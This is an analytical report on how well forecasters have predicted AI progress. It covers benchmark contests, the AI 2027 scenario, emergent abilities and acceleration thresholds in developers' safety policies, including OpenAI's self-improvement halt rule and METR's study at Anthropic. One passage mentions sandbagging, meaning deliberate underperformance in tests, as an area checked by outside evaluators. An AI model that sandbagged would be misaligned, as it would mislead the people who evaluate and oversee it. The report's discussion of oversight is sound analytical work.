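In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. The table shows the first year's results, from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

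| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

On MATH, the best system scored 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected the score to rise about 6 points in a year, but it rose 43. Progress came about three years early, since they had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

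The size of the error was partly due to luck. The 50.3 percent came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published the result on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high.

The forecasting interface also limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought that without the limit his range might have included the MMLU result, but almost certainly not the MATH result. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and Samotsvety used software without the limit. It gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3 percent even by 2026.

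Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the best score of 69.6 percent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low for MMLU, where GPT-4's score fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had already called their MMLU median of 72.5 percent too low, because he calculated that combining two published methods would give about 74.

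He also checked his reasons and found that he had correctly expected larger models to raise the MMLU score, but had forgotten that developers also train larger models on more data. He had only two results, so his good scores could be partly luck. Some people also had better information than any trend could give them. One forecaster commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

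### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on other questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

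| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that good forecasters give a 10 percent chance should sometimes happen. Four in a row is a bad sign, but it is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because the same general improvement in language models made all four more likely.

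The superforecasters sometimes misjudged how well existing models performed, as well as how fast they would improve. In the first round, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. Steinhardt thinks this was because they missed Minerva, which had just scored 50 percent. In a later round, one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the tournament's forecasts were still too low.

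The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

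Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. This supports extrapolating trends in general more than extrapolating AI trends in particular. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened.

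*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends weighting people's longer-term forecasts by their records on near-term questions. In the tournament, however, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so neither the optimists nor the pessimists have been clearly more accurate so far.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

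At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts for 2025. The 421 respondents mostly followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table's scores come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, while the survey was still open. The last column divides the gain the median respondent expected by the gain that occurred, so a figure below 1 means the median respondent underestimated the gain.

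| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These forecasts were much better than those from 2021 and 2022. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. They could add a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result, and an average of 81 percent of these ranges contained it across the five benchmarks. Only about two in five respondents gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

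The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 percent above it afterwards, and these errors partly offset each other in the overall median. The starting score of 24 percent came from OpenAI, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose own test of o3 gave about 19 percent. By Epoch AI's measurements, progress in 2025 was therefore greater than the table suggests.

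The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure, whereas threefold growth, at the high end of what they expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

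### The institute's expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters several times a year. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, the panel forecast a score of 14 percent, and the best observed score was 33 percent.

It also forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but the best model had already reached 3.1 hours in May. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, which would exceed the forecast. Even at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the May figure would grow to about 6.5 hours by the end of the year.

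According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the panel has noticed that AI is moving faster. In a survey that ended on 11 May, its members expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had predicted nine months earlier.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI companies automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares the earlier piece to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author helped write AI 2027, so the assessment isn't independent, but the 2021 text is public, so readers can check it.

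The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The average was about 0.65, with large differences between predictions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best model at 85 percent by mid-2025, up from 72. The best was 74.5 percent, so models had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain.
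- It had the leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- It had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October.
- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph first published, which contained an error.

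The graders averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally changes the mean to 0.75 and gives a median of 0.84.

A pace can be converted into a new date:

revised date = publication date + (time the scenario allowed ÷ pace)

The scenario puts the start of the final acceleration about 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved this period later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

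In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, with 0.75 as its main figure. The increase doesn't show that AI progress sped up between the two gradings, because the project also changed what it counted. It dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the very slow result on SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace.

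One of the least accurate forecasts was for uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's own research. The AI Futures Project explains that a METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The forecasters concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought, and that it had only reached the level they originally assumed for early 2025 by the end of the year. In comments on Second Thoughts, one of them says this revision is the main reason for the low score. Most of the error was therefore in estimating where AI stood in 2025 rather than how fast it was improving.

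The non-numerical predictions were mostly on track through early 2026, but those for the middle of that year were less accurate. The scenario has China's leadership merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and its authors think they would have heard if this had happened. It also gave the leading company an advantage of three to nine months, but the gap between the top American companies was probably two months at most.

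### Why panels were too low and the scenario too high

Part of the explanation is that AI 2027 deliberately described faster progress than a middle estimate would. Lifland, who co-wrote it, thought in 2025 that AI would most likely match the best human programmers around 2030, while the scenario's central path put this in March 2027. Progress can therefore be slower than in the scenario and still faster than most panels expect.

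Forecasts can also miss because of flaws in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is the main benchmark on which forecasts were too high, including those from AI 2027 and the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI found this puzzling, because earlier analyses had suggested that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's audit later found faulty checks affecting about 82 of the 500 problems, which would limit an honest score to roughly 84 percent. If so, forecasts of 85 and 88 percent were almost impossible to meet, and the shortfall is weak evidence of how fast programming ability was improving.

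Benchmark ceilings don't explain the other errors. On the log-odds scale that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks, the expected gain was 0.5 times the actual gain for Cybench and 0.7 times for OSWorld, about the same ratios as in percentage points.

AI 2027 looks much worse than 0.75 when judged on the length of real tasks. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete inside companies by a factor of more than 100. That is nearly seven doublings, or about four years of progress at METR's long-run rate. But AI 2027 gave its figures on METR's scale and had warned that real work might be different, so much of the gap comes from the change of scale.

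Whether forecasters guess too high or too low seems to depend on the type of question. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Excessive caution about AI would not by itself explain errors in both directions.

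Forecasters may be especially likely to underestimate benchmark results because they are predicting the best score by anyone, which a single successful team can raise. Researchers also tend to work on a new test once it becomes known. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review pointed to LAMBADA, an older language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Forecasters could have used such cases to estimate how often scores on a new test rise sharply.

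Developers' decisions about what to publish are another source of error. Some AI Digest respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies wouldn't want to advertise that their models were good at hacking.

Choosing bold questions can also make a forecaster look worse. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Through the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 percent hit rate would be poor for safe predictions but could be good for surprising ones.

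Forecasters differ more in the size of their errors than in the direction. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability. Practice and incentives probably help too. Steinhardt expected researchers to do worse than his forecasters, but they did better once they made formal predictions with some reward for accuracy. Beliefs about the long term seem to matter less. AI Digest respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

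### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows AI progress closely, also underestimated how much it would speed up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

Greenblatt's range may cover only the contribution of AI, in which case it should be compared with only part of METR's estimate. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If AI caused just over half of the extra 0.9x, its contribution was about 1.5x, slightly above Greenblatt's range. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x.

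Greenblatt separately estimated that AI had increased the output of research labour 1.7-fold, a figure Kokotajlo cited in August. A rise in labour output usually produces a smaller rise in the pace of progress, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so progress may have sped up by well under 1.7 times.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that he underestimated models on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected their 50 percent time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. For randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he puts it at a half to a third of METR's figure. The capability index behind METR's estimate also covers easily checked tasks, so this mistake may explain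 part of the gap between his forecast and the result.

Greenblatt also thought Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he credits the company for making a forecast but wishes it had included intermediate predictions, because without them outsiders can't score the forecast until its deadline. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI researchers by 2027 was also still open in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026).

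### Revisions and results in late 2026

METR's findings at Anthropic led many forecasters to revise their predicted dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". AI researcher Paul Christiano also predicted very rapid progress soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz replies that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration, but he also worries that some people are now overreacting.

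Some of AI 2027's predictions for 2026 can now be compared with results. The scenario has uplift from AI reaching 1.9x by the end of the year. Anthropic is somewhat behind that if AI's contribution there is about 1.5x, and on schedule if AI explains nearly all of METR's estimate. Revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been at the February grading, according to the same author's comments on Second Thoughts.

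The prediction for task length will be harder to score because METR's current tasks are too short to show whether a model has reached it. In a central version of the scenario, the 80 percent time horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's was four hours in the spring, so this would take nearly five doublings in about eight months.

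## Predicting which abilities the next model will have

A forecaster can predict the next model's score accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do. Extending the trend on Epoch AI's index in August 2025 could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's score to within about a point, but not whether the model would be better at proving theorems or at breaking into computer networks. Forecasting individual abilities is harder, and most of the research on it uses small models and multiple-choice tests.

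### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both kinds of forecast, which OpenAI attempted while it was training GPT-4. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no results from the GPT-4 run. The prediction was very accurate across that gap in compute, which is two generations by the hundredfold rule.

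The company also predicted results on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. A pass rate here is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that, over a group of problems,

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side, in natural logarithms, is 2 for a model with a thousandth of the compute, which means a typical pass rate of 14 percent. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts it by a fifth, the full-sized model gets 1.02, or a pass rate of 36 percent.

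OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The hardest problems had to be excluded because the formula requires every model to have a pass rate above zero. It can therefore predict how often a large model will succeed only on tasks that small models already manage occasionally, which rules out predicting a first success.

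Some trends also reverse. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a sensible decision, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further drop, but GPT-4 did much better.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

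In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and a larger one suddenly did well. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The table shows some of their examples.

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
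|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in maths problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Compute rises about a hundredfold from the first row to the last, or one generation by the input rule. But the thresholds aren't fixed. A smaller version of Google's PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, possibly because it had better training data.

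The last row shows how easily people can misread a model's failure. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 couldn't do it, its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without such a change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. A forecaster who had predicted that GPT-style models couldn't learn this task would have been wrong within one generation.

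### How scoring can create a jump

Many of these tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that this kind of scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, then

chance of getting the whole task right ≈ p^L

The table applies this to a task with ten steps.

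| Chance per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

On a task with ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to its whole-task score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 is half as large an improvement but adds 49 points. On a small test, the first model would probably score zero, and the later ones would seem to have acquired a new ability.

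Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden gains became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

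Strict scoring clearly explains some of the jumps, but the strict score is often the one that matters, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and a failure at the last step stops a cyberattack from succeeding. Forecasters can use per-step success rates to predict such a jump only if they know the steps beforehand and can measure how often models get each one right.

This applies especially to AI agents, whose tasks can have hundreds of steps. On a task with 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 98 to 99 percent raises the chance of finishing from 13 to 37 percent. But the formula is too simple for agents, because they can notice and repair some mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the steps aren't really independent even in arithmetic.

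Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because sudden gains also occurred on tasks where the model only picks an option. On six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that prediction error fell in small models even while their scores stayed near chance. From this they could tell that something was changing, but not at what model size the scores would start to rise.

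Later work supports a mixed verdict. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the scoring argument didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and found that results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any token of the answer. If large models behave the same way, a developer who trains only one can at best forecast the probability that it will land in the good cluster. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, scoring explains only some reported cases, and researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

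### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examine a separate problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of small open models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the results followed training compute at each step in converting the model's raw probabilities into a score.

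A forecaster who correctly predicts the probability a model assigns to the right answer may still not know whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

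On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the researchers compared the right answer with the other options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. Testing more questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can change whether the model answers correctly, and these changes don't reliably cancel out.

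They suggest also predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers. These tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude even when that probability is the same. At the time, nobody had shown that such predictions would be accurate enough to help.

### Does a given loss bring a given ability?

The best evidence for a link between a model's loss and its abilities comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mix of data and the same tokenizer and keeping nearly everything else fixed. Models with the same loss did equally well on 12 sets of tasks, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

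On eight of the sets, results improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which results began to improve. The shared threshold is surprising because the tasks differ in language and format. Du and colleagues suggest that the common factor is greater difficulty.

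Changing the scoring didn't remove the threshold on the exam questions. One of the continuous measures was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 requires no knowledge of the answer and scores 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the loss reached 2.2. Their scores did improve before then, but only because they became less confident in their guesses.

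A forecaster still could not have found the threshold from the models above it, because their results were flat. Du and colleagues also warn that further scaling may not produce new thresholds.

The link is much less regular when developers vary the data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, results got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

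The text used to measure the loss mattered too. Compared at the same loss, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on a test of answering questions in conversation than models trained on another. When the researchers measured the loss on program code instead, the order reversed. OpenAI's published series also measures loss on code, so if OpenAI changed its training data between models, the same loss might no longer correspond to the same ability in mathematics.

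The 39 percent figure probably understates what a large developer could predict. Some of the irregular trends may reflect a poor choice of models. One task showed a clearer trend in the original set of models, which covered a wide range of losses, than in a second set, which showed no trend because the losses were too close together. Averages are also easier to predict than single tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study that found clearer trends when dozens of benchmarks were combined, which is consistent with the fairly good record of forecasts based on Epoch AI's index.

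### Newer methods

Most researchers predict a benchmark score in two stages: they use compute to predict the error on the right answer, then use that error to predict the score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits accuracy directly to training compute and reports predictable results on several popular benchmarks.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also replaces the fixed formula, using a neural network trained on the records of open models. The network predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the part already observed and the model's losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. The method also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data.

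That is an improvement, but an average can hide large errors on the tasks that matter most here. A method that was off by one point on 64 tasks and by 33 points on the other two would have about the same average error. The forecaster also needs a test for the ability and some early results from that test.

Forecasts for agents also can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, predicted agents' scores on existing benchmarks, which helps estimate when models will match people on those tests.

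### The claim about the next loss level

In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which transformative abilities to expect at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and that the company may not be testing for them today. The results from Du and colleagues make it plausible that new abilities appear at particular levels of log-perplexity, but they don't show where the next such level is. To estimate that, Pachocki relies on abilities that appeared at earlier levels.

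People found all of those matches afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's plot. Since the loss falls over time, every new ability will coincide with some level of loss, whatever the cause.

The matches also depend on what counts as having an ability. Pachocki associates productive written-out reasoning with GPT-4, but Wei and colleagues reported the year before GPT-4's release that writing out steps helped LaMDA with maths problems. By a stricter standard, the ability arrived with o1, which had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 but much more reinforcement learning.

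His forecast roughly extends his own list. He names three new abilities between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, over a fall of 0.23, or one for every 0.08. At that rate, a further fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would add roughly one more. It's a reasonable guess, but he listed only abilities that seemed important enough to mention, and a different author might have listed two or ten.

The claim would also be hard to prove wrong. If a model in the window does something impressive, people will count it as a success. If it doesn't, it may still have an ability that nobody has tested yet.

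### What a real prediction would have to state

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a good starting point, because the company named a test, calculated a number and registered it before training finished. A comparable prediction for the next model would need to state:

- The model's loss, the text and tokenizer used to measure it, and the post-training and tools the model will have. Otherwise a gain from better reinforcement learning could pass for an effect of lower loss.
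- The task, the pass mark, and the number of attempts and amount of computing allowed. "Advances in deep learning" is too vague, whereas "at least five of these 20 open problems" would do.
- A probability of success, and another for an older base model given the same post-training. The difference between them is the part that the forecaster attributes to lower loss.
- Some tasks that the model will still fail. A forecaster who lists only successes can't show that the loss level separates what a model can do from what it can't.

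Suppose someone who believes in the loss threshold gives the new model a 60 percent chance of solving five of the 20 problems, and a sceptic gives it 20 percent. The odds in favour of the believer's view triple if the model succeeds and halve if it fails. But if the prediction is only that the model will do something transformative, both might give it 95 percent, and a success would not favour either view.

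In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same. A company that doesn't want competitors to read its predictions could leave a sealed copy with an outside auditor until it has tested the model.

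## Judging whether progress has sped up against its historical rate

Even a developer that can't predict what its next model will be able to do can set a rule about how quickly its models improve. OpenAI and Anthropic have such rules in their safety policies, and both state them in units of past progress. To apply one, someone has to calculate an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = current rate of progress ÷ rate in a chosen earlier period

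In November 2026, METR estimated that this factor was about 2 for Anthropic. Other estimates for the same company range from 1.1 to more than 4, depending on which models and dates the analyst uses.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. One of the three capabilities it tracks most closely is self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then have stronger security in place.

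OpenAI lists two signs that a model has reached its Critical threshold, which is fully automated AI research. One is an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist. The other is AI causing "a generational model improvement (e.g., from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3)" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since announced a rewrite of its safety rules, so the wording may change.

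OpenAI set the threshold because much faster research could create new risks before people have found ways to deal with them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, although some experts doubt the effect would be so large. A threshold based on speed suits this problem because it can be used without knowing in advance which dangerous ability will appear.

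### How long is a fifth of the step from o1 to o3?

OpenAI does not say how long the original step took, and the length depends on which version of o1 it meant. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's index and measures the time to o3's public release.

| Starting model | Time to o3 | Gain in ECI points | Points per year | A fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 31 weeks | 11.2 | 19 | 6 weeks |
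| Full o1 (December 2024) | 17 weeks | 4.4 | 13 | 3 weeks |

In the example, four weeks is a fifth of the original time, so the original step would have taken 20 weeks, which matches neither row. OpenAI dated the policy 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The clause refers to progress in 2024, so OpenAI may have meant the 14 weeks between the release of o1-preview and the announcement of o3 in December 2024, but a fifth of that is less than three weeks.

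The choice also affects how fast progress has to be. Five times the pace in the lower row is 67 points a year, and five times the pace in the upper row is 95. Even once the models are chosen, the scores are too uncertain to set a precise threshold. Given Epoch AI's interval for o3, the step from the full o1 to o3 could be from about 2 to 6 points, so the required pace could be from 35 to 90 points a year.

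The clause doesn't specify a scale either. On log-perplexity, o1 and o3 differ by about 0.002. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by that much about every five days in 2026, so on this scale the company passed the threshold long ago. The clause as written permits this reading, although the result is absurd because o3's advantage over o1 came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't show up in log-perplexity. OpenAI could remove most of the ambiguity by naming two model versions, their dates and a scale.

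### Too late, too vague and self-certified

Critics of the clause argue that it would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would not have to stop until it had made two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. On Epoch AI's index, that is 34 to 47 points, compared with 24 for the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Progress is also unlikely to jump straight from the normal rate to five times that rate, so there would be further gains before it reached that rate. The other sign of the Critical threshold would give little warning, since by then a model could do research better than the best people.

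The critics also say that nobody can measure what the clause describes, because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a superhuman research scientist. This is a problem for OpenAI because its policy lists measurability among the five conditions for tracking a risk so closely.

The vagueness is a fault, but a fivefold speed-up would be easy to detect once someone had chosen a scale. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15.5 points a year. At five times that pace, the frontier would be about 5 points above the old trend after a month, which is more than the usual error of about 3 points for a leading model. At twice the normal pace, the same gap would take four months to appear. OpenAI could therefore detect a fivefold speed-up well before six months if it tested its internal models regularly. Some waiting is still sensible, because a single strong model can look like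 a lasting change of pace.

A harder problem is who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The critics note that the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but none for self-improvement. They also object to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully, but it would make that judgement itself.

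One proposed replacement is to halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50 percent time horizon has reached two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. With a fixed level, nobody has to agree on a historical rate. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, so the proposal would need tasks far longer than METR's current ones.

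### What METR did at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so it could get there much sooner than OpenAI would reach a fivefold speed-up. METR's study is the most thorough outside attempt to find out how close Anthropic is to that threshold.

METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The researchers held about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration.

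Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw from Anthropic. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, staff numbers, code statistics, surveys, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests.

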